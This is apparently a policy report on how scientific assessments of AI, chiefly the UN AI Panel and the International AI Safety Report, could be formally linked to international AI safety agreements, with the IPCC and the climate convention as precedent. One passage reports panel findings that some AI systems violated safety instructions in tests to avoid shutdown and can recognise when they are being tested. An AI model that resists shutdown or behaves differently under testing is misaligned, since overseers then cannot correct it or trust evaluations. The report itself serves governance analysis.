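# Linking a scientific assessment of AI to international AI safety agreements

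## Assessments, agreements and the ways to connect them

An AI safety agreement here means any joint commitment by states, binding or voluntary, that aims to reduce dangers from AI systems. A formal link between a scientific assessment of AI and such an agreement is a rule that gives the experts' findings a set role in how states jointly deal with those dangers. It is an open question whether the rule should require states only to ask for the experts' work, or also to consider it or act on it.

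Two international assessments of AI already exist. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. The second comes from a panel of 40 experts that the UN created in August 2025, called the UN AI Panel here. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance. The states at that meeting have no duty to respond to the report.

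Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) observe in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that the usual comparison is with climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of governments founded in 1988, assesses climate research. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line.

States negotiate about the climate under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty in force since March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were adopted under it and contain more detailed commitments. The IPCC predates the treaty and is not part of it, so states have had to connect the two through rules and decisions.

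### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written for decision-makers. It normally involves no new research. IPCC authors, for example, read the published literature, judge how well the evidence supports each finding, and report where researchers disagree. The IPCC does not carry out studies or monitor the climate itself. The General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel the same kind of task, "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. If laboratories had published a dozen papers on new ways for models to hide their abilities, an assessor would review them and tell ministers what conclusions, if any, they support together.

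Model testing produces some of the evidence that assessors review. An evaluator runs an AI system through set tasks and measures, for example, how much help it gives with a cyberattack. Each result applies to one system at one time. Assessors can gather many such results and consider what they show together, but they do not normally run the tests themselves.

Assessors, unlike regulators, do not set or enforce rules. The classic example is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. It evaluates the sources and effects of ionizing radiation but does not set exposure limits. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, draw on its findings when they write standards. Velasco and colleagues credit separating assessment from regulation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension, though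 they see its reliance on others to act as a drawback.

Some proposals for AI divide the work in a similar way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on risks, an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, and an AI Safety Project to conduct safety research. Dividing the tasks like this requires some way to get findings from the experts to the rule-makers, and a link is one way to do it.

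Advocates start from a course of action and collect reasons for it, whereas assessors also have to report inconvenient evidence. Some expert groups fall between the two because a government or an international organization has asked them for recommendations. One was the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the UN AI Panel. At the panel's first meeting, in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that the advisory body's work had been "policy-oriented" and that theirs was scientific, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

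### "Policy-relevant but not prescriptive"

The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information". The General Assembly used almost the same words for the UN AI Panel, whose reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The formula allows conditional statements. Experts may report that a safeguard failed in a given share of published tests, or that a government would have to take certain steps to keep a risk below a stated level. They may not tell the government which level of risk to accept, since that depends on people's values as well as on the evidence. The IPCC (1998) asked in its governing principles for reports that are "neutral with respect to policy", but allowed them to deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies.

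In practice, people disagree about where informing policy becomes prescribing it. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* traces the disputes over one IPCC chart, the "burning embers" diagram, which uses blurred colours to show how the risk of different impacts grows as the temperature rises. It first appeared in the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001. The chart's authors wanted to help governments decide what counts as dangerous interference with the climate, without making the decision for them. A reviewer for the US government objected that merely implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came far too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the chart far too conservative about when dangerous impacts might begin. During the fourth assessment, a German reviewer wanted the chapter to engage more closely with 2 °C as a threshold, while an American reviewer found the whole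 thing too prescriptive. At the approval meeting for a later version, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed deleting all the dotted lines so that the figure would look neutral.

Mahony concludes that scientists and governments have to renegotiate the boundary each time the context changes. The case supports this, since the reviewers argued about the same picture for more than a decade.

Experts can also steer policy through the options they choose to examine, even when they recommend nothing. Scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment relied heavily on growing crops for energy and storing the carbon dioxide from burning them, a technique that remained speculative. National policy scenarios have increasingly included it since 2015, and Mahony reports the concern that the IPCC's pathways made it seem indispensable. The timing is consistent with that concern, but governments had also just adopted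 ambitious temperature goals and needed some such technique for their plans to meet them. An AI panel that assessed only the safeguards developers already use could similarly narrow the options governments consider.

Linking an assessment to an agreement gives governments more reason to fight over the assessment's wording, because the wording will have consequences under the agreement. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that too much government involvement can damage the credibility of the science, while complete isolation can leave policymakers with findings they have no use for.

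### The parts of a treaty system

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organizations that binds them under international law. States that want to announce an aim without binding themselves often choose a declaration. However, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, some declarations are binding, because an agreement's status depends on whether the parties intended to create obligations, not on its title.

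In environmental law, states often build a treaty system in stages, beginning with a framework convention that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties for later. *Glossary of Terms for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Salpin, Kreilhuber and Mrema, 2007) describes such a convention as a decision-making framework for the adoption of further agreements. A protocol is one of these further agreements and has its own specific obligations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was adopted under the Vienna Convention of 1985.

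A treaty's member states, or "parties", meet regularly as the conference of the parties to check how the treaty is working and take decisions. Article 7 of the UNFCCC makes the conference the treaty's supreme body and requires it to periodically examine the parties' obligations in light of new scientific and technological knowledge, among other things. This duty is loose because the article does not specify an assessor or a date.

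A treaty may also have a scientific subsidiary body, which advises the conference on technical matters. Despite its name, the UNFCCC's body consists of government representatives with relevant expertise, as Article 9 specifies. These officials discuss the science and what to ask of scientists, while the IPCC's authors assess the science separately.

Signing a treaty often does not bind a state. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. An amendment formally changes the treaty's text for all parties. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment needs every party's consent and must go through the same formalities as the original. The effect of a scientific finding therefore depends a good deal on which procedure states use to act on it. A conference can make a decision at a single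 meeting, whereas an amendment that states must ratify may take years, by which time a finding about AI could be badly out of date.

### Five kinds of link

States can tie an assessment to an agreement in at least five ways, listed below from weakest to strongest by how much each constrains what states do next. The names are this report's own labels, not treaty terms.

In a reporting link, experts present the assessment to the states in an agreement, but the states do not have to respond. The closest example in AI is the UN AI Panel's yearly presentation at the Global Dialogue, although the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, not a safety agreement. Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) called the panel and the Dialogue "linked by design".

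A request link lets the states in an agreement ask the assessors to work on a specific question. At its Paris meeting in late 2015, the UNFCCC's conference of the parties invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of global warming, and the IPCC accepted in April 2016. The states chose the question but took on no obligation to respond to the answer.

In a review link, the agreement sets dates for states to review their commitments, using the assessment as an input. The parties to the Paris Agreement hold a "global stocktake" every five years. The IISD (2016), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, noted that governments decided to bring the latest science into it. The fixed date matters most because it prevents governments from putting off the discussion indefinitely, though they can still hold it without changing anything.

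A reference link exists where an agreement's rules use methods or values that the assessment produced. Greenhouse gas accounting is the clearest case. To add up different gases, a country multiplies the mass of each by its global warming potential, which is how much a tonne of the gas warms the planet over a set period compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's fifth assessment put methane at 28 over 100 years, so ten tonnes count as 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

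Using these numbers was optional at first and later became mandatory. At the first conference of the parties, in 1995, states agreed only that they "may use" them, according to the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*. Parties to the Paris Agreement "shall use" the 100-year values from the fifth assessment, or those from a later IPCC report on which they have agreed, as the treaty's scientific body restated in UNFCCC (2022). Newer values therefore enter the accounts only after the parties agree to use them.

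The strongest form is a decision link, in which a scientific finding triggers or is required for a decision that changes what states must do. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, for example, an expert committee evaluates a substance before the conference of the parties decides whether to control it. A finding that triggers a decision pushes states to act, but requiring a finding can also delay them, because they have to wait until the experts have finished.

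This ranking is by legal force, which may not match practical effect. For example, few ministers know the warming potential of methane, but that number changes national emission totals everywhere, while a formal review held every five years can end without any new commitments.

### Several links at once, and influence without a link

One assessment body can have several links to the same agreement. The UNFCCC's *Background* page on cooperation with the IPCC mentions special reports that the conference of the parties or its scientific body requested (a request link) and IPCC guidelines that all parties use to prepare their emission inventories (a reference link). The stocktake adds a review link. The IPCC has no decision link to the climate treaties, since no IPCC finding by itself changes what a state must do.

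These links apply to different products: special reports, technical guidelines and the main assessments. Negotiators on AI could likewise vary the strength of the link across an expert body's work. For example, they could require states to use its definitions in their reporting and leave its findings about risk for discussion.

A formal link is also different from influence. Anyone can check whether a link exists by reading the agreement and the decisions taken under it. Influence is what people come to believe and do because of an assessment, which is much harder to establish. The Stern Review of 2006, which the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern, was very influential but had no formal link to the UNFCCC. No rule of the convention required states to request the review, discuss it or use its figures. The review estimated that unchecked climate change would cost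 the equivalent of at least 5 per cent of world output every year, against about 1 per cent for effective action. Politicians cited it widely, and economists argued for years over how it had weighed future losses against present costs. It also recommended policies outright, which IPCC reports may not do.

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, is a similar case. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, it helped launch the negotiations that led to the UNFCCC. It could not have had a formal link to the treaty, which did not yet exist.

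A link may equally have little influence, as when experts report on time every year to states that do not act on the findings. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, but that it does not guarantee cooperation. Where a precedent combines a strong link with a strong agreement, the link may have helped to produce the agreement, or governments that already meant to act may have been more willing to accept the link.

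## AI assessments and AI agreements as they stand in December 2026

The UN's rules on AI contain only one clear formal link between experts and states, a reporting link that the UN General Assembly created in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. All 193 UN members have a vote in the Assembly, but its resolutions on matters of policy are non-binding recommendations to states.

### The mandate of the UN AI Panel

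The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none of them represents a government. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria and recommends 40 candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration". The list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

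Governments therefore have a say in who writes the assessment, but the resolution contains no step at which they approve or amend the text.

The panel produces one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, so it can respond to a sudden development without first asking states for permission. The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution provides no new money, so the Secretary-General has to find staff support within existing resources. The Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

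Besides presenting its annual report at the Global Dialogue, the panel must update the General Assembly on its work "up to twice a year", which sets a maximum but no minimum. The Co-Chairs hear the views of governments at these sessions. Governments can suggest topics for the panel to study, but the panel does not have to take them up, so the sessions are not a request link.

The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments attend along with "all relevant stakeholders", a UN phrase that covers companies, researchers and campaign groups. Safe and trustworthy systems are one of seven listed topics, alongside gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. The President of the Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, who write a summary of each meeting. Governments do not negotiate the summary.

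Governments are due to seek agreement only after the second Dialogue, in 2027, when its Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The Co-Chairs must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. The resolution does not mention the panel's reports in connection with the consultations, so governments will discuss the panel's findings there only if someone raises them. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding 2024 UN agreement in which states first decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may also use it to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present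 form.

The Assembly limited both bodies to "the non-military domain". This rules out an assessment of autonomous weapons, which states discuss elsewhere. The boundary is less clear for general-purpose systems. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both a bank's security staff and a military hacking unit, and the Assembly did not explain how far the panel may assess such models.

### What governments proposed and dropped

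Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution and published the first version, the "zero draft", on 19 March 2025, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. Four revisions followed before the final text. They differ most in who would choose the experts, how states would then deal with them, and what political document states would eventually produce.

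| Version | Choice of experts | Contact between states and the panel | Political document to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March 2025 | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Panel presents findings to the Dialogue, whose co-chairs pass suggestions back | Co-chairs' summary only |
| Revision 1, May 2025 | Appointment committee of 20, half of them chosen by states | New "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the panel input | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
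| Revision 2, June 2025 | Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints | One session a year with the Assembly | Chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review |
| Revision 3 | As in revision 2 | Up to two sessions a year | Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review |
| Revision 4 | As in revision 2, but with no mention of states' nominations | Up to two sessions a year | Negotiated declaration |
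| Final text, August 2025 | As in revision 2, with states' nominations restored | Up to two sessions a year | "Common understandings" |

Under the zero draft, the 20 experts would have controlled all of the panel's output and defined its research areas. The 40 advisers, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups, would have contributed to the work. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025), which represents business, liked the small expert committee because it could keep up with the technology. The ICC also wanted the text to make clear that the panel would do no new research, and proposed that the panel collate information from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes. The final resolution confines the panel to existing research but does not mention the OECD or the institutes.

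Under the zero draft, the Dialogue's co-chairs were also to pass on to the panel any suggestions from participants that were relevant to its work. A suggestion is weaker than a request, but the rule would have given states a regular way to put questions to the experts.

The first revision went much further and would have created a Plenary on AI, a body of governments under the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The plenary would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and provide input to it, and would have elected half of the committee that appointed the panel's members. It would have given officials a permanent place to discuss the science, as the climate convention's scientific subsidiary body does, and also to put pressure on the panel.

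The negotiators removed the plenary and the return channel in the second revision, which the UN General Assembly received in June 2025. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the same draft was the first to describe the panel's report as "non-prescriptive". The draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and later versions required them to. Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, reported serious concerns in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the two bodies would live up to their promise of a transparent approach based on human rights.

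The plans for a political document changed with almost every draft. Under the third revision, the UN General Assembly would have adopted a resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. Under the fourth, it would instead have had governments negotiate a declaration that companies and other stakeholders could endorse. The final text replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and the declaration with common understandings. The published drafts don't include reasons for these changes, so it is unclear from them which governments wanted a weaker outcome. But every version from the second revision onwards based the political document on the Dialogues' summaries, and none mentioned the panel's report as an input.

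The negotiators also loosened the requirement to review the two bodies. The drafts required the Assembly to review them in 2027 ("shall") up to the second revision, but from the third revision they only allowed it to consider whether the bodies continue ("may").

### The vote on the panel's members

The resolution passed in August 2025 without a vote. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and expected capacity-building in return (UN press service, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

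The consensus lasted less than six months, until the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 names in the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The count does not include the other 72 member states.

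The United States objected to the panel's existence as well as its membership. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) reported that Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, added that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that she criticised the selection as "non-transparent". Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The final list included two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allow for any nationality.

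Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian Andrei Neznamov, who it alleged had close ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list of members and asked them to agree on, and then publish, how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a core issue in the panel's work.

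America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, which left the United States almost alone in voting against it. The United States also has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent, according to estimates that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) later cited. An agreement on the most advanced systems would therefore do little without the United States, however many other countries take the panel's findings seriously.

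### What the panel has produced

The panel's Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. They briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. In the *EU Statement* (2026), the EU's delegate thanked them and looked forward to a first report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety.

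Several of the panel's findings are directly relevant to safety agreements. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal by themselves, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which can make test results misleading. The panel concluded that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

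The panel counted dozens of governance instruments already in use and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Institutions that could independently assess the capabilities and risks of AI systems remain "embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but it may arrive too late.

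These findings would help states decide whether they need an agreement, but they would be harder to write into one. To define a commitment, negotiators would need to know, for example, which test results should count as dangerous, and the report's summary is much less detailed than that.

The members had full discretion over the content. They describe the text as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. No government has endorsed the text, so a state can dismiss a finding it dislikes without contradicting anything it accepted earlier.

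The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the panel's report was published. Delegates had a summary in all six official UN languages, but the panel's page offers the full report only in English and French. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the two days. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes included bridging divides between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. Many participants wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it. The panel had raised all of these subjects, but developing countries had been raising them for years before the panel existed, so the overlap is weak evidence that the report shaped the discussion.

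In September 2026 the panel issued a thematic brief on AI agents and misalignment, in which systems pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the older International AI Safety Report, which has a narrower mandate than the UN panel. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage those risks, and it makes no policy recommendations. It does not cover most of the wider benefits of AI, whereas the UN panel has to assess opportunities as well as risks.

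An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, in time for an AI summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before one in New Delhi. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. The British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

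The report's connection to states is looser than the UN panel's. Governments at Bletchley Park asked for the report, and its main editions have been timed for the summits that followed. The link rests on custom, since no treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to present the report or any summit to put it on the agenda. It also depends on governments continuing to pay for the work and host the meetings.

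### Agreements that an assessment could serve

The most developed agreement is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. States that ratify it must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, while each state can choose how to deal with risks from other private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

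The tasks of the convention's conference of the parties include exchanging information on important technological developments and considering amendments. Either of the two assessments could be useful for this work. But the treaty does not name an outside assessor, and its focus on rights covers only some of the dangers the UN panel described in July.

States have also made voluntary commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks of an AI system would be severe without safeguards. A scientific assessment could supply much of what is needed to set these thresholds, including definitions and evidence on which tests are reliable. An assessment could also be linked to the more recent Paris Call for AI Security. Supporters of a political call can adopt an assessor's definitions quickly because no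 parliament has to ratify the change, but they can drop them just as easily.

The United States and China have an arrangement on AI incidents. During an incident, both governments need facts about a particular system within hours or days, which a yearly report or a review of published research cannot provide. Assessors could still help beforehand, for instance by proposing a common severity scale so that both sides mean the same thing by "serious incident".

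A broader agreement is so far only a proposal. In Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a risk management framework for AI within a year. That deadline would fit the UN calendar fairly well, because the panel's next report, the second Dialogue and the start of the Assembly's 82nd session all fall before it. But Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

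### The Security Council and the November vote

Any framework would need at least the United States and China to accept it, and the two governments took opposite positions at a Security Council briefing on AI on 23 September 2026. The US representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organizations, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view would serve some major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly. President Donald Trump, also speaking at the UN, said that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

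These speeches make it unlikely that Washington would accept a UN body whose findings obliged it to act. Either government might take a different position in private, however, and the arrangement on incidents suggests that limited bilateral deals are possible. The panel also has no assigned role in the Security Council. The Council deals with threats to international peace, many of them military, and resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the panel's remit.

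A second dispute arose in November in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the draft's title refers to supporting the functioning of the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the resolution, if adopted, would confirm the UN as a convener of talks on civilian AI for development. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said it also calls for giving developing countries wider access to the technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it.

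The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, EconoTimes reported, citing a UN press release of 25 November. Russian media report 42 abstentions, and Russia's mission dates the vote to 24 November. On either count, fewer than half of the participating states voted in favour. Those in favour included Brazil, China and India.

The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, before the real discussions had begun. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft created no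 duplicate processes, and Chumakov accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions.

Britain and the EU had welcomed the panel in February and opposed a Russian text about it in November, so the 57 votes were not a rejection of the panel itself. Some other states had practical concerns. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

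Still, the vote is relevant to any plan for a stronger link, because governments that agreed on the panel's mandate without a vote in 2025 could not agree fifteen months later on a text expressing support for it. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. None of the provisions described in the press coverage would require states to respond to the panel's findings, so adopting the draft would probably leave the existing link unchanged.

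### How the existing ties compare

| Tie | What the rule or practice provides | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue | Panel presents its annual report; states need not respond | Reporting link |
| UN AI Panel and the General Assembly | Up to two updates a year, at which the Co-Chairs hear states' views | Reporting link |
| UN AI Panel and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact | States review the Compact in a set session; the panel's report is not a named input | None, though close to a review link |
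| International AI Safety Report and the AI summits | Authors publish main editions before summits | Reporting link by custom |
| UN AI Panel and the Council of Europe convention, the Paris Call or the US-China arrangement | Resolution 79/325 makes no provision | None on the panel's side |

The link to the Compact's review would be the easiest to strengthen, because the session is already scheduled and governments will be discussing their AI commitments there anyway. They would only need to agree that the panel's latest report must be among the documents they consider. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue could propose this during their 2027 consultations, and it would not require amending a treaty or changing the panel's mandate.

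## How the IPCC is connected to the UN climate convention

The IPCC is formally separate from the climate convention. It has its own founders, governing meeting of 195 governments and elected chair, and the convention's conference of the parties cannot give it orders. The UNFCCC secretariat describes it as "an independent body". In practice the separation is less complete, because almost all the same governments belong to both. States join and leave the two separately, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both. A few clauses in the treaty and a much larger number of later decisions connect the two.

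### From expert panel to treaty

In 1985, scientists at a workshop in Villach, Austria, predicted that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. They suggested a small task force that could, if necessary, start work towards a global convention. *Pocket Guide to Climate Science and the UNFCCC* (Scholes, Scholes and colleagues, 2021), a handbook for negotiators from developing countries, recounts that the workshop led in 1986 to an advisory group of only seven members. After much politics in Washington and at the UN, the IPCC soon replaced it.

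The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded that panel, the IPCC, in 1988. Climate scientists had already published plenty of research, but *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, points out that there was no established forum for reviewing it all and making sure that governments considered it together.

*General Assembly resolutions on Protection of global climate* contains the texts that turned this review into a negotiation. In resolution 43/53, of 6 December 1988, the UN General Assembly endorsed the new panel and asked it for recommendations as well as an assessment. These were to cover strategies to limit climate change and "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". One of the IPCC's three working groups was called "Formulation of Response Strategies". Because governments had asked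 the IPCC to help design a treaty, the rule that its reports should not prescribe policy would have made little sense at this stage.

The IPCC published its first report in August 1990, along with a paper on legal measures. The UN General Assembly had already recommended that negotiations start as soon as possible after the panel adopted the report, so their start depended on when the report was finished. On 21 December, the Assembly adopted *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), resolution 45/212, without a vote. The resolution created an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to write a framework convention, if possible before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

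Resolution 45/212 gave the IPCC a supporting role. The negotiating committee had to take the panel's work into account, and its secretariat had to supply the IPCC's first report, including the legal paper, at the opening session. The head of the secretariat also had to cooperate with the IPCC so that the panel could answer requests for advice during the talks. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections, identifies this as the point when the task of formulating policy responses passed from the IPCC to the negotiators.

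The resolution does not explain why the Assembly separated the two tasks. For many governments, the split was probably as much about who would negotiate as about protecting the science from bargaining. In 1989 the Assembly had expressed concern that few developing countries took part in the IPCC, and had called itself the appropriate forum for political action on the global environment. The new committee was open to every UN member, and a special fund helped poorer countries attend.

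According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*, the committee held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, with more than 150 states taking part. In the foreword to the IPCC supplement, the IPCC's chairman explained that the panel chose six topics for an update of its report in March 1991, after considering views that several countries had expressed at the committee's first session. The update was ready in February 1992, three months before the negotiators finished. States and scientists had thus begun to use something like a request link before the treaty existed.

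The UN AI Panel was set up as an assessor with no mandate to propose treaty terms, a role to which the IPCC was narrowed only in 1990. However, the panel has no counterpart to the climate negotiating committee, because nobody has told a group of governments to write an AI safety agreement using the panel's report.

### Scientific advice in the text of the convention

The UNFCCC mentions the IPCC by name only in Article 21, "Interim arrangements". Under paragraph 2, the head of the interim secretariat "will cooperate closely with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" so that the panel can supply "objective scientific and technical advice" when it is needed. The drafters took most of this wording from resolution 45/212.

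Article 21 requires the convention's staff to cooperate with the IPCC but places no duty on the IPCC, which did not sign the convention. It also allows the staff to consult other scientific bodies. The article was written for an interim period that ended with the first conference of the parties in 1995, but the secretariat still cites it as a basis for the relationship. This weak and supposedly temporary provision has been enough because both sides wanted to cooperate.

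Article 9 of the UNFCCC sets up the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), the committee of government experts that advises the conference. It must provide "timely information and advice on scientific and technological matters", while "drawing upon existing competent international bodies". The IPCC is the obvious such body, though the article does not name it.

SBSTA has left the large scientific assessments to the IPCC, although its first task under Article 9 is to "provide assessments of the state of scientific knowledge relating to climate change". Read literally, that task could have created a second IPCC within the treaty, with government officials as its authors. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, SBSTA's chair described the body at an early session as a link between competent international bodies and the conference, and asked for a clear mandate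 to communicate with the IPCC. SBSTA has since concentrated on another of its Article 9 tasks, answering the scientific and methodological questions that the conference puts to it.

### How findings travel through SBSTA

SBSTA normally meets twice a year. IPCC officers present new findings and take questions from delegates, who then negotiate a few paragraphs of conclusions. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, heads of delegation take up these conclusions when they negotiate the decisions of the annual conference. After trying to carry out the decisions, governments come back with requests for research on what they found they did not know.

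After the IPCC approves its summary line by line, a finding must therefore pass through two more negotiations before it can appear in a decision under the convention. The parties work by consensus, so a single determined government can hold up the text at each stage.

At the June 2025 session, for example, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, gave the keynote at a research dialogue, and two leaders of its working group on impacts held a special event on adaptation. According to the IPCC's *Matters related to UNFCCC and other international bodies* (2025), a progress note by the convention's secretariat, SBSTA welcomed the update on the seventh assessment and "encouraged" the panel to start a methodological report on removing and capturing carbon dioxide. This fairly typical diplomatic wording left the IPCC free to decide when to begin.

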